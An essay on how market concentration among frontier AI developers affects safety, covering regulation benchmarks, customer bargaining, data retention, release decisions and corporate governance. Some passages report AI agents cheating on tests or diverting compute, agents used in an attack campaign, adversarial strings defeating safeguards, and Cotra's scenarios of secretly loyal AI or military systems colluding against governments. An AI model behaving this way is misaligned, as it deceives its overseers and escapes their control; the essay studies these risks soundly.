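If only one developer remained, it would be easiest to compare its new models with its older ones. Developers already make this comparison. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, for example, describes the new model as significantly more robust than its predecessor. On Gray Swan's test, Anthropic's rate improved from 14.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, but someone who saw only Anthropic's figures wouldn't know that another developer had reached 0.8%.

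Basing a company's limit on its own past results also removes the main advantage of Shleifer's formula, because the company can influence the limit. Suppose a regulator sets next year's limit at this year's cheating rate. A company that cuts its rate from 8% to 2% has to stay at or below 2% from then on, while one that stops at 6% still has easy improvements left for later years. Economists call this incentive to improve slowly the ratchet effect.

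A dominant firm could set up rival teams instead. Two teams that test the same model separately may find faults that one would miss, and a large company can afford both. But because they share an owner, a regulator cannot rely on comparing their reports. A regulator might, for example, pay each of two divisions the cost that the other reports for a safety test. If each test costs $10 million but both divisions report $30 million, their owner receives $60 million for tests that cost $20 million. The owner can also end the rivalry at any time. Google had two leading AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, until it merged them in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

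Open-weight and foreign models would provide a comparison that the dominant firm doesn't control. Anyone can test an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw copies already in circulation. But these models would currently set a low standard. The four open-weight models in Gray Swan's cheating test scored between 16.6% and 44.1%, where lower is better, so even Claude Opus 5, at 14.1%, did better than all of them. A regulator can test a foreign developer's published models in the same way, but usually can't demand its internal records.

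These models are also less useful for judging new dangers. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Testing a weaker model could have shown how well ordinary safeguards work, but not how to control an ability that model didn't have. Regulators will face this problem more often the further ahead the dominant firm is.

Absolute standards can be applied without rivals. A regulator could ban the sale of any agent that cheats in more than 1% of test runs, even if every existing model exceeded that limit. Of these substitutes, only absolute standards address faults that all developers share. They also suit severe dangers, where being better than average is not enough. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers use absolute standards, which is why the leading company can receive a C+.

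The regulator still has to decide where to set the limit. It can start from the harm the public is willing to accept, but it also needs to know whether a company could meet the limit and at what cost. FAR.AI could answer that question for its minimum standard by pointing to defences that other developers already used. If there were only one developer, a standard built this way would contain only what that company already did. To ask for more, the regulator would have to pay for its own research into better safeguards or rely on the company's account of what was possible.

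## What customers can demand when they can leave

A dominant firm's customers would have nowhere else to buy a model as good. When there are several strong developers, a business that dislikes its supplier's terms can switch to another developer, or threaten to. This gives customers some power over developers, but customers don't always use it to make AI safer.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that customers can discipline a supplier by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. A company may not know why customers left. Complaints identify the problem, but the company can ignore them if the customers have no alternative. Complaints therefore carry more weight when the people making them could leave.

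Hirschman also thought exit could be too easy. Nigeria's railways, for example, stayed bad even though lorries competed with them for freight. The shippers who cared most about good service switched to lorries instead of pressing the railways to improve, and the government covered the railways' losses. Exit also achieves little when all suppliers have the same fault, because each one replaces the customers it loses with unhappy customers from the others.

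### What it costs to switch

A customer gains by switching only if

yearly gain × number of years it lasts > switching cost

where the switching cost includes money, time and lost work. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, trace much of this cost to experience. A business that builds a product on one model learns how that model tends to fail, and adjusts its instructions, tests and software to suit. It has to redo some of that work for an unfamiliar model.

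Suppose an insurance company pays $1 million a year for an AI agent that handles claims, and a rival developer offers an equally good model for $850,000. The cost of switching depends on whether the insurer already uses the rival's model for other work:

| Work needed to switch | Insurer with one supplier | Insurer that already uses both |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting prompts | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Building and running tests | $90,000 | $20,000 |
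| Connecting the model to claims and payment systems | $120,000 | $10,000 |
| Training staff | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $300,000 | $60,000 |

Switching saves $150,000 a year. The insurer with one supplier would recover its costs only if the saving lasted more than two years, which is hard to count on when new models appear every few months. The insurer that already uses both suppliers would recover its costs in less than five months.

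The switching cost also limits how badly a supplier can treat a customer. If a rival's advantage is likely to last only a year, the first insurer gains by leaving only when its supplier's terms are more than $300,000 worse than the rival's. For the second insurer, the threshold is $60,000. Many American businesses already pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, so their switching costs are probably closer to the second insurer's.

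Developers can influence how hard it is for customers to leave. Xu and colleagues model a developer that sets its price and decides how much to publish about adapting its AI model, knowing that a competitor will arrive later. Published tools help customers now but also make it easier to adopt the competitor's model, so a developer that wants to keep a customer may publish less. If experience with the model matters a great deal, the developer instead charges a low price at first, so that the customer builds up experience that makes it harder to leave. Customers are harder to keep when they can reuse their experience with another model.

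### Bargaining over discounts

Businesses often buy tokens in advance at a discount. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic took a hard line on further discounts once customers had used up those tokens, which gave OpenAI an opening to be more flexible.

A customer is in a weak position when its tokens run out, because its staff and software already depend on the model. OpenAI's offer gives the customer something to bargain with, even if the customer would rather stay with Anthropic. But Anthropic was willing to refuse discounts, which suggests that it expected most customers to stay. A dominant firm could be even stricter, since its customers would have to pay the full price, use less or accept a much weaker model.

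### The dispute over stored conversations

A second dispute, in the summer of 2026, was directly about safety. Many businesses had agreements for zero data retention, under which an AI developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. From 9 June, Anthropic required 30 days' retention for Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, on every platform that offered them.

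Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Anthropic promised that its staff would see conversations only if its systems flagged them for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. It also promised to delete the data after 30 days unless an investigation or the law required keeping it.

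Many customers objected. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an anonymous adviser to businesses who described an "almost allergic reaction". Some executives feared that developers would learn their trade secrets and build competing products, although OpenAI and Anthropic have said that they don't train models on business customers' data. Companies also looked at running open models on equipment they controlled. This takes more technical skill, and the models may be less capable at work such as coding and financial analysis.

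Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks but admitted that it posed a real risk to the business, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI did not follow, and its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) confirmed on 19 August that eligible customers could keep zero retention. It also previewed a system in which software looks for patterns across conversations that the customer stores. OpenAI would learn the type and severity of a problem but wouldn't see the conversations.

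On 1 September Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company designed it with more than 100 customers, and its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and all the American banks that regulators consider globally important. Customers can keep conversations in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, though customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

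OpenAI's announcement probably didn't cause this change by itself, because news of Anthropic's new plan broke only a day later and consulting 100 companies takes longer than that. But OpenAI had offered zero retention all along, so a bank that complained to Anthropic could point to a supplier that already met its requirements. This is close to Hirschman's ideal case, in which customers explain what they need and the supplier knows they could leave.

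Few customers seem to have left Anthropic altogether. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that the share of American businesses paying the company rose by 1.1 percentage points in July, and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports a further rise of 0.34 points in August. But in Fable 5's first month, the model accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, while OpenAI's leading model accounted for 25% of those they bought from OpenAI. Ramp attributes this to price, since Fable 5 cost about twice as much. The retention rule may also have contributed, because businesses could avoid it by using Anthropic's older models. A dominant firm's customers could also refuse its newest model, as long as the firm kept selling the old ones.

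The concession weakened safety. Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, so the monitoring it had called essential didn't cover them. The system's public test version arrived only in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real example of the danger, an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions.

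The final arrangement may still be better than the original rule. Pogorelec explains that when Anthropic's software detects a suspicious pattern, it creates a report without prompts or answers for the customer's security team. Banks and hospitals that couldn't accept the June rule can now use the model under supervision. But the customer's staff, rather than Anthropic's, investigate the warnings, which works well if a criminal has stolen an employee's password but less well if the customer itself is misusing the model.

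Small customers gained less from the dispute. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June policy still applies to subscribers without business contracts. OpenAI's promise is also limited, because the company reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero retention. If it did so while Anthropic kept its new system, Anthropic would have the better retention terms for those models, and customers could again use one company's terms to bargain with the other.

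### When a supplier withdraws a model

Individual users sometimes get their way. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users had grown attached to the older model's warm manner and protested online. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that paying subscribers could have it back.

No other company sold GPT-4o, so users who wanted it couldn't get it by leaving. They could only cancel their subscriptions and spend the money on a rival such as Claude or Gemini. The threat of cancellations may have contributed to OpenAI's reversal, but its speed suggests that public complaint was the main cause. The reversal lasted only until February 2026, when OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT and said that just 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

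The restoration probably did not make users safer. The warmth that some users fought to keep was closely related to the model's tendency to flatter and agree, which worried safety researchers. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Later in August, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him.

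Suppliers can also drop their customers. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models. Windsurf, which made a popular AI coding tool, said it had less than five days' notice. OpenAI was then reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting customers.

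Other suppliers kept Windsurf in business. It bought some access to Claude through third parties, offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount, and let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts. But many programmers preferred Claude, so these were imperfect substitutes. After the sale to OpenAI fell through, Cognition bought Windsurf in July, and Windsurf regained direct access to Claude. If Anthropic had been dominant, losing access to Claude might have put Windsurf out of business. Because Anthropic sells its own coding tool, it would have had a commercial reason to let that happen.

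### The Pentagon and the limits on military use

The largest customer dispute was over what a buyer may do with a model. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

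On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the department's classified networks. OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons, but its contract accepted the principle that the department could use the models for all lawful purposes.

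Having another supplier made it much easier for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's limits. If Anthropic had been the only frontier developer, the department would have had to accept the limits, use a weaker model or force the company to drop them. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production. Few other customers have such powers, so the case is a poor guide to what an ordinary business could achieve.

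Many members of the public moved the other way. They deleted ChatGPT after OpenAI announced its agreement, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. Within days, Altman admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy, and OpenAI added clearer wording against domestic surveillance. Competition let one customer escape a supplier's limits and, a few days later, gave millions of others a way to punish the new supplier.

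### Whether buyers reward safety

These disputes suggest that it matters whom an unsafe product harms. If it harms the customer, the supplier can charge more for a safer one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, finds that market pressure does much more to prevent accidents that harm a product's customers than accidents that harm other people.

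The number of competitors has opposing effects on harm to customers. Suppose a piece of safety research costs $50 million and makes a product worth $1 more to each customer. A monopolist with 100 million customers could raise its price by $1 and collect an extra $100 million, so the research would pay for itself. If four equal companies shared those customers, each could collect only $25 million, and none would do the research for the extra revenue alone.

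Close competitors have a further reason to invest in safety, because a safer product can attract their rivals' customers. If the research also won a company 4 million new customers, each worth $10 in profit, the company would gain $65 million in total and the research would be profitable after all. In the economic models that Trout reviews, companies selling close substitutes may even spend more on safety than is best for society, while companies whose products differ a lot behave more like monopolists and spend too little. Many businesses already use several AI models for similar work, so AI companies should have a fairly strong incentive to prevent visible failures.

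The incentive is weaker when customers can't judge a product's safety. An insurance company will notice if an AI agent pays the wrong claims, but not if the developer skipped testing whether the agent could help with biological weapons. Reputation can make up for some missing information, but Trout's review finds that it works less well as the number of competitors grows. Low profits are another problem, since several studies have found that companies in financial difficulty have less safe products or more workplace injuries.

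*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer supplying many competing businesses. In one example, several travel agencies use the developer's AI model to answer customers' questions, and it might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for travellers.

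Each agency invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because having fewer accidents than its rivals lets it take business from them. If doubling the safety training halves the cost of avoidable accidents, and the agencies' services are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas give these results:

| Competing agencies | Safety training per agency, compared with the level best for industry profit | Safety training per agency, compared with a market of two |
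|---|---|---|
| Two | 15% more | the same |
| Five | 53% more | 17% less |

These figures assume that the agencies add some training of their own. The last column falls because each agency earns less when it has more rivals, so it has less to gain from preventing accidents. More competition among an AI developer's customers therefore doesn't guarantee a safer product, even though competition makes them invest more than they would if they acted together.

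The developer may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose better training would cost it $6 million and save ten agencies $1 million each. The training is worth doing because the total saving exceeds the cost. But if the developer can raise each agency's fee by only half of that agency's saving, it collects $5 million and loses $1 million. The agencies would gain by paying more, but each negotiates separately and none wants to pay for a benefit that its rivals will share.

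A dominant developer's customers can still reward it for safer models by paying higher fees, but the reward may be too small. Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards would raise investment, although very strict ones could drive the developer out of the market. The main analysis has only one developer, so it doesn't show whether several would do better. It also covers only ordinary errors that extra training can reduce, not catastrophes.

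Buyers have even less reason to prevent disasters that would hit the whole economy. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models companies that give work to AI agents, which may spend some of their computing power on tasks their owners don't want, such as cheating on a test. The more computing power agents divert, the greater the chance of a loss for everybody. In the simplest version of the model, companies ignore the risk they impose on others and buy more AI capacity than is good for society, though a version with two industries can produce the opposite result.

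### When customers want leniency

Customers can also use competition to get something dangerous to others. Victor Bennett and three colleagues examined this in a 2013 study of 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Drivers usually want their cars to pass, but when a car passes that should have failed, everyone else breathes its exhaust.

Garages with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they had failed, so strict inspections lost them business. The state capped the price of a test, which made it harder to compete on price and may have pushed garages to compete by being lenient. The study compared garages facing different levels of competition rather than assigning competitors at random, but the loss of customers after a failed test fits well with the explanation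 that competition encouraged leniency.

A business that wants an AI model to refuse fewer requests is like a driver who wants an easy test. Suppose a model's safeguards cost a security company $100,000 a year in refused work, and removing them would expose other people to $1 million a year in expected harm. If switching to a more permissive supplier cost $50,000, the company would gain $50,000 in the first year, while society would lose $950,000. Anthropic's retention rule had the same weakness, because customers gave up privacy while much of the benefit went to possible victims of cyberattacks.

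Evaluators that depend on developers for money or access could face similar pressure, because developers with more evaluators to choose from could more easily find a lenient one. A government could reduce this pressure by assigning evaluators itself. When buyers' interests match the public's, they can still push developers to be cautious, as when a bank insists on protection against stolen passwords.

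### A second supplier when the first one fails

A second supplier helps customers bargain, and it can also keep a business running when the first one fails. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. One estimate put the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines one at a time.

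The failure affected fewer than 1% of Windows computers, and CrowdStrike had several large competitors, including Microsoft. That didn't help an airline that had installed CrowdStrike's product on all its check-in computers, because no company can replace its security software in an hour. A choice of suppliers protects a customer from a sudden failure only if the customer has already prepared to use a second supplier. For the insurance company in the earlier example, that means paying for the tests and connections before anything goes wrong.

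If a developer's service is down 1% of the time, a customer with one supplier loses service for about 88 hours a year. With two such suppliers whose failures are unrelated, both are down only 0.01% of the time (1% × 1%), or about 53 minutes a year. But if a fifth of each supplier's downtime comes from a cloud company they both use, the customer has no working model for about 18 hours a year. In November 2025, a failure at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude.

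Wrong answers are harder to guard against than outages, because different models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models shared many errors even when different companies had built them.

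Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, or from mistakes in the answer key. The agreement still matters to a business that uses one model to check another. Suppose the insurer's first model makes a mistake on 100 of every 1,000 claims, and a person reviews any claim on which the second model disagrees. If the second model errs on 10% of claims, independently of the first, and chooses at random among three wrong answers, about 3 mistakes will go unnoticed. If it instead errs on half of the claims the first model got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of the claims they both got wrong, 30 mistakes will go unnoticed.

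Attacks can also work on more than one company's model. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions used open models to create strings of text that overcame safeguards. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, but rarely on Claude 2. A customer that left ChatGPT after such an attack would have gained little by moving to Bard, but would have been much safer with Claude 2. Before relying on a second supplier, a business can look for shared weaknesses by running both models on the same past cases and attacks and counting the failures they share.

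## Decisions that rest on one company's board

A customer with two suppliers can keep working if one fails. But when several developers each decide whether to release a dangerous model, a single wrong decision can harm the public.

Suppose five developers have each built a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. If they judge independently, the chance that all five hold the model back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The chance that at least one releases it is

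1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

or 41%. With a single developer, it is 10%.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even when all five developers want what is best for the public and are equally good at judging danger, because each makes some error and the one that underestimates the danger most decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should defer to the group. If the five developers took a majority vote, at least three would have to be wrong at once for a release to happen, and the chance of that would fall to about 0.9%.

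The calculation favours a single company only if that company makes fewer decisions. A dominant firm that made five such decisions, each with an independent 10% chance of error, would also have a 41% chance of making at least one error. However, five competitors may each be more likely to make an error than a company on its own, because they are under pressure to race and so have a reason to take less care. The same arithmetic applies to decisions to run a model internally, as OpenAI did before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

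### Safe models that nobody releases

A developer can also make the opposite mistake and hold back a model that would have been safe and useful. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared the two kinds of error in 1986. In what they called a polyarchy, any one of several decision-makers can approve a project, so a project that one rejects may still be approved by another. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. A polyarchy therefore approves more good projects than a hierarchy does, but also more bad ones.

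If each developer also has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a safe model, a single company deprives the public of one safe model in ten. With five independent developers, all five would have to make the same mistake. The table compares several arrangements, assuming that every person or company involved is wrong 10% of the time:

| Who decides | Chance that a dangerous model comes out | Chance that a safe model never comes out |
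|---|---|---|
| One developer | 10% | 10% |
| Any of five developers | 41% | 0.001% |
| Five developers by majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| One developer that needs two internal approvals | 1% | 19% |
| Any of five developers, each needing two approvals | 4.9% | 0.02% |

Whether five developers are better than one depends on how much harm a dangerous model does. Suppose nine models in ten are safe. Of every 1,000 possible models, five developers would release about 90 more safe ones and about 31 more dangerous ones than a single developer would. The public gains from having five only if the harm from a dangerous release is less than about 2.9 times the benefit of a safe one (90/31). The harm from an unreliable travel assistant would probably be below that limit, but the harm from a model that helped someone start a pandemic would not.

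In the last row of the table, five developers that each require two independent approvals make fewer errors of both kinds than one developer that requires a single approval. The way a company makes decisions can therefore matter as much as the number of companies.

### Shared mistakes and repairable harm

Real developers don't judge independently, since they use similar training methods and similar tests. Suppose that half the time all five share a single judgement, and the other half they judge separately. The chance that at least one releases the dangerous model falls to

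0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 41% = 25%

but the chance that all five release it rises from 0.001% to 5%. The chance that nobody releases a safe model also rises to 5%. Developers that think alike behave more like a single company, so the public loses some of the benefit of having several.

Developers can also follow one another. The clause about rivals' releases in OpenAI's safety framework makes a second dangerous release more likely once a first has happened, and two releases are harder to undo than one. The clause doesn't make the first release more likely.

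Rivals can sometimes repair the harm one developer causes. If one company's model helps criminals break into computers, another company's model may find and fix the flaws they use. With five developers and a chance r that the others repair the harm, the chance of lasting harm is 41% × (1 − r). It falls to 10%, the figure for a single developer, only when r reaches about 76%. If the single developer could repair some of its own mistakes, r would have to be higher still. Such a high rate may be achievable for software flaws, which companies can patch, but it is much less likely for a new pathogen or for a published model whose copies nobody can recall.

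### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI has something close to the two approvals in the table. An internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that a Safety and Security Committee can then halt the release, even if the model meets OpenAI's thresholds.

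The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The foundation holds 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. A memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general sets out these powers, so OpenAI would probably find them harder to drop than a voluntary policy.

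The committee reduces errors only if its judgement differs from the chief executive's. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. If two approvers shared the same judgement half the time, the chance that both wrongly approved a dangerous model would be 5.5%, compared with 1% if they always judged independently. OpenAI has taken some steps to separate the two boards. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board as an observer without a vote.

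The foundation also has a lot of money at stake. For every $1 trillion of OpenAI's value, a pause that cut that value by 5% would cost the foundation $13 billion. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Aprill still thinks the settlement gives stronger protection than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants.

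### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's arrangement is designed to keep financial interests away from the people who choose most of its directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, states that the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds this power. The trust could at first elect one of five directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It now elects four of seven.

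The public offering closed on 20 November, when Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, sets out how the final prospectus divides votes and profits:

| Holder | Voting power | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one special share | Elects four of the seven directors | None |
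| The seven founders, through one special share | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | None from this share, though they also own ordinary shares |
| Holders of ordinary shares, including the public | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes |

Ordinary shareholders therefore can't outvote the founders when the founders agree. Employees hold another class of share, which carries votes on a few specified matters but no right to profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders can't agree, their special share votes the same way as the ordinary shareholders. The special share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

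One of the trust's four board seats is less secure than the others. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reports that a board committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat, or its removal of that director without cause, and let employees vote instead. The trust needs this seat for its majority. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, adds that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee. Anthropic can put an executive there because the trust's power over the board exempts the company from a stock-exchange rule that requires independent members.

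In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That gives staff a formal check on trustees who make a bad choice. It also means that in a dispute over safety, people whose wealth depends on Anthropic's shares could choose who holds the deciding vote.

The trust had four trustees and one vacancy when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The trustees work in global health, national security, economics and physics, and the best known is Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. They serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and existing trustees choose new ones. Eleven people, the seven founders and four trustees, can therefore choose the whole board except for the designated seat. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

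The trustees can't block a release simply by objecting to it. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that the filing gives them no authority over daily management and strategy, so they work mainly through the directors they choose and the advice they give. Anthropic's safety policy does require their approval for decisions that rely heavily on comparisons with rivals. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule that sends release decisions to the board.

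The agreement that governs the trust also isn't public, as the LessWrong contributor loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Loops presumes that the agreement lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. If so, the size of that majority would matter to anyone who relied on the trust to restrain a dominant firm.

These arrangements protect Anthropic's directors from impatient shareholders but not from competition or the company's financial obligations. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow the growth of AI capability on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over much of its research. Zinner puts the payments due under Anthropic's contracts at $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so it could make those payments during a pause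 of several months. A longer pause would be harder because its commitments total roughly $900 billion, spread over many years.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A board with the legal power to stop a company also needs people to obey it. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit, which controlled the business, dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. According to Fortune (2026), nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

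Fortune reports that safety concerns played a part in the board's decision, but an independent review cited by Stokel-Walker attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. This disagreement makes the episode weak evidence about what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model. It is better evidence that a board with full legal authority over a company can still fail to enforce a decision that staff and investors oppose.

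The employees' threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, and it already had rights to OpenAI's technology and the data centres to run it. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

Competition for staff weakened the board in this case. A dominant firm's employees would have fewer places to continue the same work, so its board could probably resist their pressure for longer. That would make the public safer if the board was right, but if the board was wrong, or was the one that wanted to take the risk, employees would have lost one of their strongest ways to object. Researchers who distrusted the company's leaders couldn't take their skills to a more careful competitor, whereas Anthropic's founders were able to leave OpenAI and start one.

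OpenAI's current safety committee has a narrower task than the directors had in 2023. Staff might resist halting one release less than dismissing a chief executive, because it is a smaller step. But a halt would also cost them money if it reduced the value of their shares, and several companies would still be willing to hire them.

### From a lead of months to power over governments

Rivals can repair one another's mistakes only while their models are similarly capable. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that this parity may not last. Software makers already rely on AI to find and patch flaws as fast as other AI systems discover them, and Cotra expects auditors, police forces and armies to depend on AI for protection too. They can currently choose between suppliers because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another in capability.

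Cotra is concerned about what happens when AI systems do most of the research that improves AI. Each improvement would then speed up the next, so a lead of the same number of months would give a developer a much larger advantage in capability. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of the next. If capability on some scale doubles once a year, the leader's model is 2^(3/12), or about 1.2, times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the leader's model is 2³, or 8, times as capable.

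At that point other companies' systems might be no defence against the leader's. Cotra describes two ways in which the leader could use its position:

- It could sell its AI to the government, whose police and armed forces would come to depend on it. If the company had secretly trained the AI to obey its chief executive, officials would no longer control their own agencies.
- It could keep its best AI to itself and use it to design weapons that threatened even the US military.

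Both outcomes require research to accelerate a great deal within a short time, and Cotra says much depends on how fast this happens. In August, Anthropic privately estimated that AI had not quite doubled the pace of the company's research. The writer and technologist Ramez Naam raised a more general doubt in 2014, arguing that self-improving AI systems may not set off an explosion of progress if each gain in intelligence is much harder to achieve than the last.

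The leading company would also need computers that belong to others. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so a cloud company or a government could cut them off if it noticed the danger in time. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thinks governments are more likely to take over AI companies than to lose to them. The US government's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic makes that plausible. Nationalisation would stop a company from overpowering the state, but it would put a few officials, instead of a few executives, in charge of the most capable AI.

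If Cotra is right, one firm can come to dominate a market with several strong developers before regulators have time to react. The obvious precaution would be to keep the developers level with one another, but this would be difficult to arrange. Cotra also admits that it conflicts with reducing the risk that AI systems escape human control, since developers in a closer race have less time to make their systems safe. Cotra is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law.

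Having several developers might not be enough protection, because they could all make the same mistakes. Cotra points out that companies are likely to train their systems in broadly similar ways. If that training left two countries' military systems with aims their governments didn't intend, the systems might cooperate with each other against both governments.

### The case for spreading the decisions

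Many of a developer's decisions have no correct answer, so a calculation of errors leaves them out. These include whether an army may use a model for surveillance, which researchers get early access, and what the model should refuse to discuss. With several developers, people who reject one company's decision can look for another company. A dominant firm's board would in effect decide for everyone. Revell (2026) reports in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* that Altman named the concentration of power and loss of control over AI as the two main risks.

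Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, discusses one such decision by Anthropic in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Anthropic had a policy that could silently worsen its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI. Researchers objected that Anthropic hadn't told users, and the company reversed the policy. Konwinski accepts that many people at the leading companies are thoughtful, but he objects that they assumed the decision was theirs to make, and argues that "good intentions are not a governance system".

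Konwinski also argues that wider participation would make AI safer. Medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because many capable people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. In AI, a few companies hold the best models and the largest computers, so researchers usually have to join one to study them. Konwinski proposes a research commons, funded by governments, donors and companies, that would give independent scientists computing power and access to the most advanced models. Konwinski compares this to the early internet, whose inventors kept its basic standards open when telephone and computer companies had strong incentives to close them.

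The argument against wider access is that it helps attackers as well as researchers. Konwinski concedes that more capable systems could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and that the instinct to centralise access can seem reasonable. The internet is an imperfect comparison because publishing a way for computers to communicate did not give anyone a weapon. Restricting Claude Mythos Preview gave software makers time to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, some of which criminals might have found first if everyone had received the model at once.

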